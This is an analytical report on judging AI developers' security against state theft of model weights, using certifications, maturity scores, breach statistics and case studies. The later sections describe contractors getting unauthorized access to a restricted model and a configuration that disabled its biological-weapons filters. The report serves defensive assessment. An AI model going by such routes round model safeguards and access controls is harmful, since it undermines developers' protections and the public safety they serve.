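Companies often present ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports alongside maturity scores, but neither gives a grade. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Under it, a company identifies its risks, chooses controls to address them, checks its own work and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor then certifies that this process meets the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The standard lists 93 controls, but a company may leave some out if it explains why, and it may limit the certificate to particular offices or products.

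A SOC 2 report is a report that accountants write on a service company under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and the controls it relies on. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether those controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they operated over a period, often six months or a year. If managers are supposed to check every quarter who has access, the auditor asks for evidence of those checks.

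A SOC 2 Type 2 report is better evidence that staff followed their procedures than a self-scored C2M2 level is. C2M2 is better at showing how far a company has gone beyond the basics, and in which areas. Neither an ISO 27001 audit nor a SOC 2 report requires the auditor to try to steal anything.

### From a high score to a failed attack

A high maturity score is evidence of readiness only if routine practices leave fewer weaknesses and fewer weaknesses mean fewer successful attacks, even when the attacker is a state. The score must also cover the systems that hold the weights.

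The claim about routine is the easiest to accept. The Department of Energy argues that an organisation is more likely to keep up an ingrained practice under stress, and that its results depend less on who does the work. For example, a company that automatically cancels employees' logins on their last day will miss fewer than one that relies on managers to remember.

Maturity model scoring allows for some gaps in a company's security routines. Suppose a company with 10,000 machines installs urgent updates on 98 percent of them within a week. Its staff could fairly rate the practice "largely implemented" even though 200 machines would still be open to attack.

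Fixing some of a company's weaknesses does less to stop a state than a petty criminal, because the state looks harder for those that remain. Say a company has 20 weaknesses, and a criminal has a 2 percent chance of finding and exploiting each one. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. If the company fixes ten of them, that chance falls to 18 percent. A state with a 30 percent chance on each weakness has a 99.9 percent chance of getting in before the fixes and a 97 percent chance afterward.

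These figures are invented, and they assume that any single weakness is enough to let an attacker in. A company with several layers of defence would do better. But a state will also have zero-days and insiders, which diligent updating does not stop.

C2M2 lets each organisation decide which threats matter to it. The Department of Energy gives the example of a company that holds no confidential data, which may worry about an outage but not about data theft. This flexibility is useful in a model for both gas pipelines and hospitals, but it also means that two companies can both reach level 3 after preparing for quite different attackers.

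### Do better controls predict fewer breaches?

Most evidence that good security practice goes with fewer breaches comes from ordinary companies facing ordinary attackers. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues tried to forecast incidents using only measurements made from outside an organisation's network, much as commercial security ratings do. The 258 measurements covered signs of poor security such as badly configured servers and spam sent from the organisation's addresses. They trained a statistical model on this data and tested it against more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. The model flagged 90 percent of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of those that did not.

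That is an impressive result, but most of the model's flags would be false alarms if incidents are rare. Suppose 20 organisations in every 1,000 have an incident in a year. The model would flag 18 of them, along with 98 others, so only about one in six flagged organisations would have an incident. An outside scan also can't examine an isolated network, which is where a well-run developer would keep its weights.

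In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' questionnaire answers about individual security controls with records of insurance claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were about six times less likely to have had an incident than those that did not. Requiring a second login check was associated with a much smaller reduction, a factor of about 1.4, and only when companies required it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

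The gap between those two results is a good reason to distrust any score that counts all controls equally. But the factor of six probably overstates the benefit of secure settings, because a company that automates them is likely to do many other things well. Insurance claims also come from incidents that a company noticed and that cost it money, such as ransomware, so someone secretly copying a file would seldom lead to a claim.

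Neither study tested maturity scores or measured how well defences hold up against states. A proper test would need a large set of scores and a reliable record of which companies states had stolen from. The scores are hard to obtain. The Department of Energy runs free C2M2 evaluations for energy companies, but its *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* programme page states that the department never collects the results. A reliable record of thefts would be even harder to obtain, because many state operations stay secret.

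### What the score covers

An organisation that uses C2M2 chooses which part of itself to evaluate, such as a department, a building, a product line or a network zone. The Department of Energy calls this part the "function". The guidance recommends picking a part that manages security uniformly, because otherwise groups with different habits have to agree on a single answer.

Limiting a maturity assessment to one part of an organization makes the score more accurate for that part but can give a less accurate picture of the whole. An AI developer might assess the network that its finance, sales and legal staff use, where practices are uniform and mature. Its weights would be on training clusters, researchers' machines and rented servers, where different teams follow different rules. A developer that publishes a score should also list the systems it covers and say whether they include every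 system that can read the weights.

The Department of Energy suggests that an organisation that has evaluated several of its parts could combine the results by taking the lowest level in each domain, a simple average, or an average weighted by importance. It also warns that a combined score can mislead and that the range of results may be more informative.

### How an average hides the way in

C2M2 rates its ten domains separately. An executive who wants one number might average them, but the average can hide a serious weakness. A developer at level 3 in nine domains and level 1 in third-party risk would average 2.8 out of 3. It might have thorough inventories, strict logins and well-rehearsed incident plans. But suppose a contractor maintains the monitoring software on its training cluster, and nobody has checked the contractor's security since signing the contract. If the contractor has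 30 employees and no security team, a state could break into it and use its credentials to log in to the cluster.

Suppose a developer is at level 3 in nine domains, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a theft, and is weak in a tenth, which has a 30 percent chance. If the risks are independent, its total yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.7, or 36 percent. A second developer at level 2 in all ten domains, with a 3 percent chance in each, has a lower average maturity of 2.0 but also a lower total risk of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percent. Ranking the two by average maturity would put the riskier developer first.

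Using the lowest score instead of the average would rank these two correctly, but it can be too harsh because the domains overlap. Strict access rules might limit the contractor's login to a few harmless functions, and good monitoring might catch someone using it to copy a large file. A low score in third-party risk is dangerous only if nothing in the other nine domains makes up for it. With either score, an assessor still has to trace the route from the contractor to the weights to find out whether anything does.

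The Department of Energy also cautions that organisations often aim for the top level in every domain, which may not be worth the money. This is sensible advice for an electricity company with a limited budget, but a developer that expects a state to search for its weakest domain has less room to economise.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of senior American officials. It had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft's login system uses to mark the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. With the key, the group could forge these tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and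 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft's cloud services had ISO 27001 certification, SOC 2 reports and approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the US government uses to vet cloud services. The Cyber Safety Review Board nevertheless concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

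The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. Cloud companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for its business login system, but staff still replaced keys by hand, and infrequently, in the older consumer system. In 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

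A consumer key should not have worked for business email. But Microsoft had set up a shared service that listed the valid keys for both systems, and had not properly updated the code that was supposed to tell the keys apart. With the old key and this faulty code, Storm-0558 could access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

An evaluation of only the business login system could have found a mature, automated process for replacing keys, while a separate evaluation of the consumer system should have found a serious gap. Both scores would have been accurate, but the attackers used a key from the consumer system to enter the business system. An AI developer would have a similar weakness if its well-defended store of weights accepted logins from a neglected internal tool.

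The Cyber Safety Review Board also interviewed other leading cloud providers, which allows a rough comparison. It found that they maintained controls that Microsoft lacked. The big providers hold much the same certificates, so customers could not have used them to tell which provider was neglecting its keys. The board recommended that the government update FedRAMP and create a process for special reviews of approved services after serious incidents.

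As of the board's March 2024 report, Microsoft had not established how or when the group got the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed, but it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, and it took six months to correct the statement. A company with some of the world's best-funded security staff could not reconstruct the theft of one of its most valuable secrets, which bears directly on whether an AI developer would know that its weights had been stolen. Microsoft could at least cancel the key, which it did on 24 June 2023.

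One case isn't enough to establish how often certified companies lose their most important secrets, and the board examined this one because it had gone badly. Still, it is strong evidence that a certificate doesn't prove a company could stop a capable state.

### The case for maturity models

The same intrusion is also the best argument for maturity models, because it involved ordinary failures that C2M2 and similar schemes are meant to catch, such as keys that nobody replaces. Storm-0558 had already entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the device of an engineer who had joined in an acquisition. The device was probably compromised before the acquisition, and Microsoft let it connect without detecting the compromise. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in 2023, the group almost immediately turned to phishing (sending deceptive messages) to get back into the mailboxes.

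A capable state will use easy methods while they work. If a developer blocks the common ones, the state has to use a zero-day exploit or risk a human agent, both of which are scarcer and may expose the operation. Theft remains possible, but fewer states can attempt it, and they can do so less often.

Routine practice also caught the intruders. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed Storm-0558 when Microsoft had not. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the department's security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. The alert worked only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log.

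This kind of habit would earn a high score for monitoring, and it worked against a state, but slowly. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, whereas an ordinary fast connection can copy a large model in a few hours. A developer needs controls that block the copying, because an alert weeks later would come after the weights had been stolen.

Maturity scores are most useful for ruling developers out. Suppose 20 percent of developers are ready for a given state attacker, and that 95 percent of ready developers score well on a maturity model, as do 60 percent of unready ones. A high score then raises the chance that a developer is ready from 20 percent to only 28 percent, while a low score cuts it to 3 percent. These figures are guesses, but a low score is more informative than a high one as long as nearly every ready developer would score well and many unready ones would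 too. A developer at level 1 for access management has almost certainly not built the defences that RAND lists for SL4, and an assessor can establish this without hiring elite hackers.

### Extending CMMC to advanced AI

In December 2025 Congress took a step towards a maturity scheme that covers model weights. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual US defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The definition of those systems includes model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to build them. As far as possible, the framework should draw on NIST's publications and extend existing defence schemes, including CMMC.

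The framework must address insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft, and prioritize the most capable AI systems. For these, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computers used in intelligence, military command and weapons. This goes well beyond ordinary CMMC, which covers unclassified information. Companies that develop, run, store or host such AI for the department would have to comply as a condition of their contracts. But the secretary must also weigh the security benefits against how much the rules would slow AI development, and this could weaken them considerably.

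The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that Congress set no deadline for the framework or for the requirements on contractors. It asked only for a progress report by 16 June 2026. CMMC itself grew out of the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the department finished it in the autumn of 2025. If the AI framework takes equally long, it will arrive in late 2031, two or three years after the date by which the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the highest security level.

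Section 1513 also applies only to AI that the department acquires. A developer might use its newest model internally for months before anyone buys it, and during that time the model's weights could fall outside the requirements. Section 6601 of the act addresses state theft more directly. According to Lawfare, it assigns the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The guidance covers developers whether or not they sell to the military, but compliance would be voluntary.

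## What breach rates can and cannot show

A breach rate is the number of successful intrusions per organisation per year in a defined group. It measures how often protection failed, whereas certificates and maturity scores describe what a company does to protect itself. Insurers use such figures to price policies, and a reliable one for frontier developers would let assessors answer much of what checklists leave open.

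### The parts of a breach rate

A breach rate is the number of breaches per organisation per year. If 200 companies suffer 30 breaches in three years, the rate is 30/(200 × 3), or 0.05 per company per year. The rate depends on which organisations are included, the period covered and the definition of a breach.

The rate also depends on how many breaches anyone hears about. Someone has to notice the intrusion, and then someone has to make it public:

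public rate = true rate × share detected × share of detected breaches disclosed

Suppose each company suffers an average of 0.2 thefts a year, notices half of them and discloses 40 percent of those it notices. The public record will then show 0.04 thefts per company per year, a fifth of the true rate.

Few laws require companies to disclose a theft of model weights. Most breach notification laws cover personal data. US rules require listed companies to report cyber incidents that matter to investors, but the Justice Department can allow a delay on national security grounds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, required developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it led to death or injury.

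### Where the numbers come from

The best-known source is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the nineteenth edition of a study by the US telecoms company Verizon. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, send in anonymised case records. This edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and contains more than 31,000 security incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. Verizon calls an incident a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. If a developer found an intruder on the server holding its weights but couldn't tell whether the intruder had copied them, Verizon would count that as an incident but not a breach.

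Verizon's report counts breaches but can't give a breach rate, because nobody knows how many organisations its contributors were in effect watching. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, appeared in 48 percent of the breaches. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against the common mistake of concluding that a company has a 48 percent chance of a ransomware attack. The figure covers only organisations whose defences failed, and only cases that someone noticed and that reached a contributor. Verizon also acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its sample and that ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are easy to collect.

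The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, estimates that a typical firm's chance of having at least one significant incident in the next year rose from 2.5 percent in 2008 to 9.3 percent in 2024. The estimate comes from a model that uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents, which the data company Zywave compiled from public sources such as breach notices, company filings and lawsuits.

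The Cyentia Institute calculated that 9.3 percent by dividing by the number of organisations in its incident database, because nobody knows how many exist worldwide. Every firm in the calculation has therefore had a publicly known incident at some point. Suppose the database holds 1,000 firms and 93 of them have an incident this year. If another 9,000 similar firms have never had one, the rate across all 10,000 is 0.93 percent.

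The Cyentia Institute calls its figure an upper-bound estimate and prefers it because it is cautious, but it is cautious only about incidents that become public. If a state copied a firm's secrets and nobody noticed, the theft is missing from the numerator, and the firm may be missing from the denominator too.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside before anyone notices, rather than how often breaches occur. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, draws on its own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that intruders plant on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run, averaged 393 days.

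Even those long dwell times are underestimates, because Mandiant can measure only intrusions that someone eventually discovered. If just over half of all espionage intrusions are never discovered, the true median dwell time is longer than the longest Mandiant has recorded.

Mandiant also records who first found evidence of each breach. The victim did in 52 percent of investigations and an outside party did in 34 percent. In the other 14 percent, the attackers announced themselves, often to demand a ransom. A state that had copied a model would have no reason to announce itself. If those 14 percent are excluded, outside parties found the first evidence in about 40 percent of the remaining investigations.

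### Espionage, sector and size

State-affiliated groups were behind close to 15 percent of the breaches in which Verizon identified the type of external attacker. *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Positive Technologies, lists money as a motive in 88 percent of breaches and espionage in 13 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 because an attacker can have both motives.

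Espionage was a motive in 71 percent of breaches at utilities, 33 percent in public administration and 3 percent in finance. Some of this variation probably comes from how Verizon gathers cases. Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on large espionage campaigns this year, and utilities had only 597 breaches, few enough that a single campaign could account for most of them.

An AI developer could plausibly belong to either of two sectors. Espionage was a motive in 16 percent of breaches in the "Information" sector, which covers software publishers along with newspapers, film studios and phone companies. The share was 5 percent in "Professional" services, which include scientific research. Moving a developer from the first sector to the second would cut its apparent exposure to spies by about two-thirds, even though the company would be the same.

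Breach data are also hard to interpret by company size. In the third of breaches where Verizon knows the victim's size, 94 percent of the victims had no more than 1,000 employees. Yet the Cyentia Institute finds that firms with more than $100 billion in revenue are about 3.5 times as likely as the median firm to have an incident in a given year. These findings can both be true, since small firms are so numerous that they suffer most of the breaches even at a low rate each. The risk for the largest firms has also fallen since 2008, although the Cyentia Institute puts the drop at half in its key findings and a third in its main text.

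Neither headcount nor revenue measures how much a state wants what a company has. A developer with 900 employees would count as a small organisation in these figures, alongside dental practices and building firms.

Combining the two datasets provides almost no information about a frontier developer's risk of state espionage. The Cyentia Institute estimates that information companies have an 8.4 percent yearly chance of an incident, and espionage was a motive in 16 percent of that sector's breaches. Multiplying these figures would give a 1.3 percent yearly chance of state espionage.

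### Why crime fills the counts and states break the averages

The public record of breaches will consist mostly of crime, even if spies are equally busy. Criminals need many victims and usually have to reveal themselves to get paid, whereas spies want the victim never to find out. A ransomware gang, for example, locks a company's files, sends a demand and often publishes the names of victims who refuse to pay.

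In the Cyentia Institute's timeline, reported incidents stopped growing for several years from about 2013. The study links the plateau to attackers' move to "low and slow" methods and to investigators' preoccupation with state groups at the expense of ordinary crime. The flat count may therefore partly reflect incidents that went undetected or unreported.

State attacks appear among the costliest incidents, but mainly when they are destructive. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined the 103 largest losses of 2015 to 2019 and found state-affiliated actors behind one in five. The destructive NotPetya malware of 2017 alone caused nearly a fifth of the total losses. Like insurance claims, a list of the largest losses would probably miss a secretly copied file.

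Even with better reporting, an average breach rate would not show the risk to companies that a state targets. Most criminals attack whoever is easiest to rob, but a state chooses what it wants and then looks for a way in. If a state targeted five of 10,000 technology companies and stole from three of them within a year, and no others were breached, the average rate would be 0.03 percent, while the rate among the five would be 60 percent.

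### No known thefts in twenty developer-years

Another approach is to count only thefts from frontier developers. The calculation below illustrates this approach and is not an estimate of the actual risk. It covers five developers over four years, or 20 developer-years, and assumes that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights in that time.

A clean record limits how high the risk could plausibly be, though it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If thefts happen at random, at an average of *r* per developer per year, the chance of seeing none in 20 developer-years is e^(−20*r*). Statisticians conventionally set the upper bound at the rate where this chance drops to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is where 20*r* = 3, so *r* is 3/20, or 0.15. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* observations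 without an event.

A rate of 0.15 means each developer loses its weights about once every seven years. At that rate, the five developers together would average three thefts in four years, and the chance of no thefts would be only one in twenty. Any lower rate, including zero, fits the record better, so 0.15 is an upper limit rather than a best guess.

This assumes that every theft becomes known. If only one in five does, the rate of known thefts is *r*/5, and the chance of a clean public record is e^(−20*r*/5), or e^(−4*r*). Setting 4*r* = 3 gives a ceiling of 0.75 thefts per developer-year. At that rate, the five developers would have suffered about fifteen thefts, three each, and there would still be a one in twenty chance that none had become known. If only one theft in twenty becomes known, the ceiling rises to 3 per developer-year, so the clean record rules out very little.

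The figure of one in five thefts disclosed is a guess. It follows from the earlier example, in which companies notice half of all thefts and disclose 40 percent of those, but nobody has measured either share for model weights.

Two other assumptions lower the ceiling. The first is that thefts come to light quickly. If they take about a year, as the BRICKSTORM intrusions did, the most recent year provides hardly any evidence, which leaves 15 developer-years and a ceiling of 0.2, even if every theft eventually becomes known. The second is that the five developers are independent, but a state that found a flaw in equipment they all use might steal from all of them in the same month. If either all five are robbed or none are, there are only four independent years of observation, and the ceiling is 3/4, or 0.75, with perfect disclosure.

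The premise of no confirmed theft holds only under a fairly narrow definition. No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights, but a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, both within the past four years. Each leak apparently came from someone outside the company who had received the model legitimately. If the five developers include Meta, and any unauthorised copy counts, the record contains one event and the ceiling rises from 0.15 to 0.24. Including Mistral as well raises it to 0.31. The count of state thefts from a developer's own systems remains zero, since no other incident at an AI developer is publicly known to have involved frontier weights.

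### Four state intrusions into technology companies

Technology companies that held something a state badly wanted are a better guide than the average company. Four well-documented cases span sixteen years. Google, US officials and press reports have attributed three of them to China, and the US government attributed the fourth, the SolarWinds operation, to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

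| Company | What the intruders got | Time before discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009–10 | Intellectual property, reportedly including source code for its password system | Google did not say | Google |
| RSA, 2011 | Data about its SecurID login tokens | About two weeks or less | RSA, during the theft |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Control over updates to its Orion software, and so a way into its customers | About 15 months | FireEye, a customer |
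| F5, 2025 | Source code and details of unfixed flaws in its BIG-IP products | More than a year, according to Bloomberg | F5 did not say |

The Google theft was part of Operation Aurora. The New York Times reported that the intruders took the password system's code in less than two days.

RSA made small devices that generate login codes for other companies' staff. An RSA employee opened an emailed spreadsheet that exploited a zero-day in Adobe Flash. RSA's security staff spotted the intruders quickly by any normal standard and tried to stop them, but the intruders still got data out. Within months, attackers used the stolen data against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

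At SolarWinds, the intruders hid a back door in an update to network management software, which up to 18,000 customers installed. They then broke further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, fewer than one in a hundred of the organisations that had installed the update. The intruders chose these targets from among the customers who happened to install it, and a frontier developer would have to expect to be chosen. SolarWinds learned of the operation only after FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, investigated an unfamiliar phone on an employee's login account. A customer also detected the intrusion by Storm-0558, the group that stole Microsoft's signing key.

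F5 makes equipment that manages traffic to large organisations' websites and applications. It learned in August 2025 that it had been hacked and announced this in October, after the Justice Department allowed a delay. Bloomberg linked the intrusion to the BRICKSTORM malware.

Like AI developers, all the victims in these cases had capable engineers, and two of them, RSA and F5, sold security products. But source code and token data are far smaller than model weights, so a developer that limits outgoing traffic could have days to react where RSA had hours. The intruders also wanted most of this material to get into other organisations, whereas weights are valuable in themselves, which may make a state willing to spend more to steal them.

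The list has a serious selection bias because it contains only successes. It would look the same whether states had succeeded in four of ten determined attempts on companies like these, a 40 percent success rate, or four of 400, a 1 percent rate. Companies seldom announce failed attacks and may not recognise them. Google said the 2009 campaign had targeted at least twenty other large companies, but there is no public count of how many kept the intruders out.

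The four cases can still produce a rough number, again as an illustration. Suppose an analyst lists twenty technology companies whose secrets a leading state wanted throughout those sixteen years. That makes 320 company-years and four known thefts, or 0.0125 per company per year. If one theft in five becomes known, the true rate is 0.0625, which gives each company a 22 percent chance of at least one theft in four years. With a list of ten companies, the chance is 39 percent. Both lists imply annual rates far above the 1.3 percent from the sector averages, but the analyst drew them up already knowing which companies had been robbed.

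### "We have seen no sign of theft"

Developers can reply that they know more about their own systems than any dataset can show. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a US company that wrote a report on AI risks for the State Department, described a lab official who argued that there was no reason to think a theft had happened because there had been no sign of one. Gladstone also reported that many technical staff at frontier labs privately doubted that their security could withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker.

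The strength of the official's argument depends on how likely the lab is to notice a theft. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a state has or hasn't stolen a lab's weights, and the lab would notice one theft in five. Learning that the lab has noticed no theft should lower their estimate from 50 percent to 44 percent. If the lab would notice nine thefts in ten, it should lower their estimate to 9 percent.

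So it is useful for the official to ask how the lab would have found out about a breach. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. If such a company discovers an intrusion after 393 days, the logs from the first 303 days are gone, including those of the break-in and possibly the theft. According to Mandiant, sophisticated intruders also erase logs as they go and favour equipment that produces few logs.

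A lab can measure how likely it is to notice the theft of its weights. A trusted team could copy a dummy file the size of the weights by several routes, without warning the security staff, and count how many of the copies the staff detect. If they detected nine out of ten, the absence of any sign of theft would be real evidence that none had occurred. Without a result like that, the lab may have seen no sign of theft only because its monitoring is weak.

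### Can anyone confirm that a system is secure?

Herley (2016), a Microsoft researcher, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that this difficulty affects the whole field. The argument starts from the fact that one successful attack proves a system insecure, but no observation can prove it secure, because the attack that would break it may not have happened yet.

Herley also concludes that experts can learn that their list of recommended security measures is too short, but never that it includes unnecessary ones. For example, a single theft from an isolated network would refute the claim that such a network is *sufficient* to keep a developer's weights safe from a top state. Refuting the claim that an isolated network is *necessary* would require identifying a developer that is safe without one, which nobody can do. Even ten years without a known theft wouldn't prove that a developer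 is safe, since a theft could have gone unnoticed or could still happen.

In IEEE's interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley says, "If I tell you something is insecure, you can't ever prove me wrong." He advises people who make such claims to say what evidence would change their minds. This is good advice for anyone who writes a list of minimum controls like RAND's, and equally for sceptics who think no developer could ever keep out a top state, because they too can explain away any clean record.

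In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym reject the wider complaint that security can't be scientific. They argue that many such complaints rest on logical empiricism, a school of philosophy that tied scientific knowledge closely to observation and that later scholars largely modified or abandoned. Engineers also can't observe that a bridge will never fall, so they infer that it is safe from tested materials, load calculations and regular inspections.

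The comparison with bridges works well for parts of a system. Engineers can show, for example, that a data diode lets data through in only one direction. It works less well for a whole company because attackers, unlike the wind, can study a design and target its weakest point. Neither side can appeal to an agreed standard, either. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, by Herley and van Oorschot, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research.

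It is more practical for a developer to claim readiness against a specified attacker than to claim security in general. An outside team can test the claim that ten professionals with $1 million and six months would fail to copy the weights. A successful theft counts against the claim, and repeated failures support it. The testers know whether they got the file, so undetected thefts don't distort the result. After ten independent failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance that the next attempt succeeds would be about 26 percent, and after thirty it would be just under 10 percent. These limits apply only to attackers no better than the testers, and to the system as it was when tested.

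## What smaller security incidents reveal

A near miss is an event in which a defence fails but the harm it was meant to prevent does not occur. For model weights, this includes any lapse at a developer or its suppliers that could have helped a thief but did not lead to the weights being stolen. No state theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so assessors have to learn what they can from smaller failures.

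### When small failures predict large ones

The idea comes from industrial safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If all three have the same causes, a factory can learn to prevent major injuries by studying its far more common, less serious accidents.

The method fails when small and large incidents have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company treated its improving injury rate as a sign that its plants were safe. But the number of workers who slip on a wet floor is of very little use in predicting whether a tower will overfill with fuel.

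How much a developer's smaller lapses reveal about the risk of weight theft depends on whether its defences can fail together. Suppose a thief must get past three layers, each of which fails independently one time in ten. The theft then succeeds one time in a thousand. If an incident shows that the first layer fails half the time, the chance rises only to one in 200. But if a thief can exploit a weakness common to all three layers in 5 percent of attempts, such as a supplier with access to everything, the chance is about 5 percent. An incident is therefore most worrying when its cause could also affect the systems that hold the weights.

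### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023 an intruder reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the incident among the industry's notable lapses. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the intruder read employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 but not the public. It has not published how it found the intruder or how long the access lasted. The incident was a near miss for the weights, but OpenAI probably did lose algorithmic insights.

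Two accidents at Anthropic in March 2026 exposed internal information without an attacker. First, a misconfigured content management system, the software used to publish web pages, exposed information about Mythos Preview, an unannounced model. Days later, a packaging error made public the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Digital Applied's *Anthropic Double Breach* (2026) puts the first leak at about 3,000 files and the second at 512,000 lines of code, but the article is dated one day before the second leak, so its figures may be unreliable. The leaked source code did not contain model weights, because Claude Code sends requests to a model that runs elsewhere.

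In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that the group had gained access on the day the model was announced. Fortune (2026) dated the announcement to earlier that month, so the group had had access for less than three weeks when Bloomberg's report appeared.

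One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group also benefited from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and AI training startup. Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report", which suggests it learned of the access from outside. The company had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's environment.

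Anthropic disclosed a similar case in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which supply people to rate a model's answers, obtained an API key (a code that lets a program send requests to a model) and used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

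### One Mythos incident or two?

The forum group and the labelling contractors may be part of the same incident. Both cases came to light in April 2026 and involved access to Mythos Preview through an outside company's staff, and Anthropic apparently learned of both from outsiders. Both are also consistent with access lasting two weeks.

The details differ, though. The press described a forum with one member at an evaluation contractor, while the risk report described several people at labelling companies. In April Anthropic said the activity took place in a supplier's environment, whereas the August account concerns the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. A member of the group and the company could have described one event this differently, but the accounts differ on who was involved as well as how. The public evidence does not show whether there were one or two incidents,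 so any count of Anthropic's incidents should allow for either.

The answer makes little difference for judging Anthropic's suppliers. People at an outside company had access to one of Anthropic's most capable models for weeks, and Anthropic found out only when someone else pointed it out. The access was still much less damaging than a theft of the weights would have been, because Anthropic could end it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the most likely serious misuse of the contractors' key was distillation, which would have preserved some of the model's abilities after Anthropic revoked the key.

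Anthropic's human feedback platforms also had a fault that lasted much longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off the biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors. The same setting stopped the system from recording flagged conversations, so reviewers saw no sign of the fault. Anthropic later searched the 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but still concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

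### Other developers and their suppliers

Other developers have had comparable lapses. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had accidentally published a key to dozens of the company's private models. A security firm, GitGuardian, had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. The key let its holder query the models but did not give access to their weights.

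In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz contacted the company. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models anyway, so a thief would have had little reason to look for them. Google disclosed in August 2025 that intruders had copied business customers' contact details from a sales database with no evident connection to its models. Among the smaller incidents at developers, only the leaks of Meta's weights in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024 gave unauthorized people access to model weights. These examples are not a full count and cannot be used to rank the companies.

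Some of the most informative reports come from organisations that work with developers. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, described two incidents that it considered near misses. In March 2026 someone stole an API key from a researcher's personal server, where a software fault had disabled the login check. Over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR had received the credits free.

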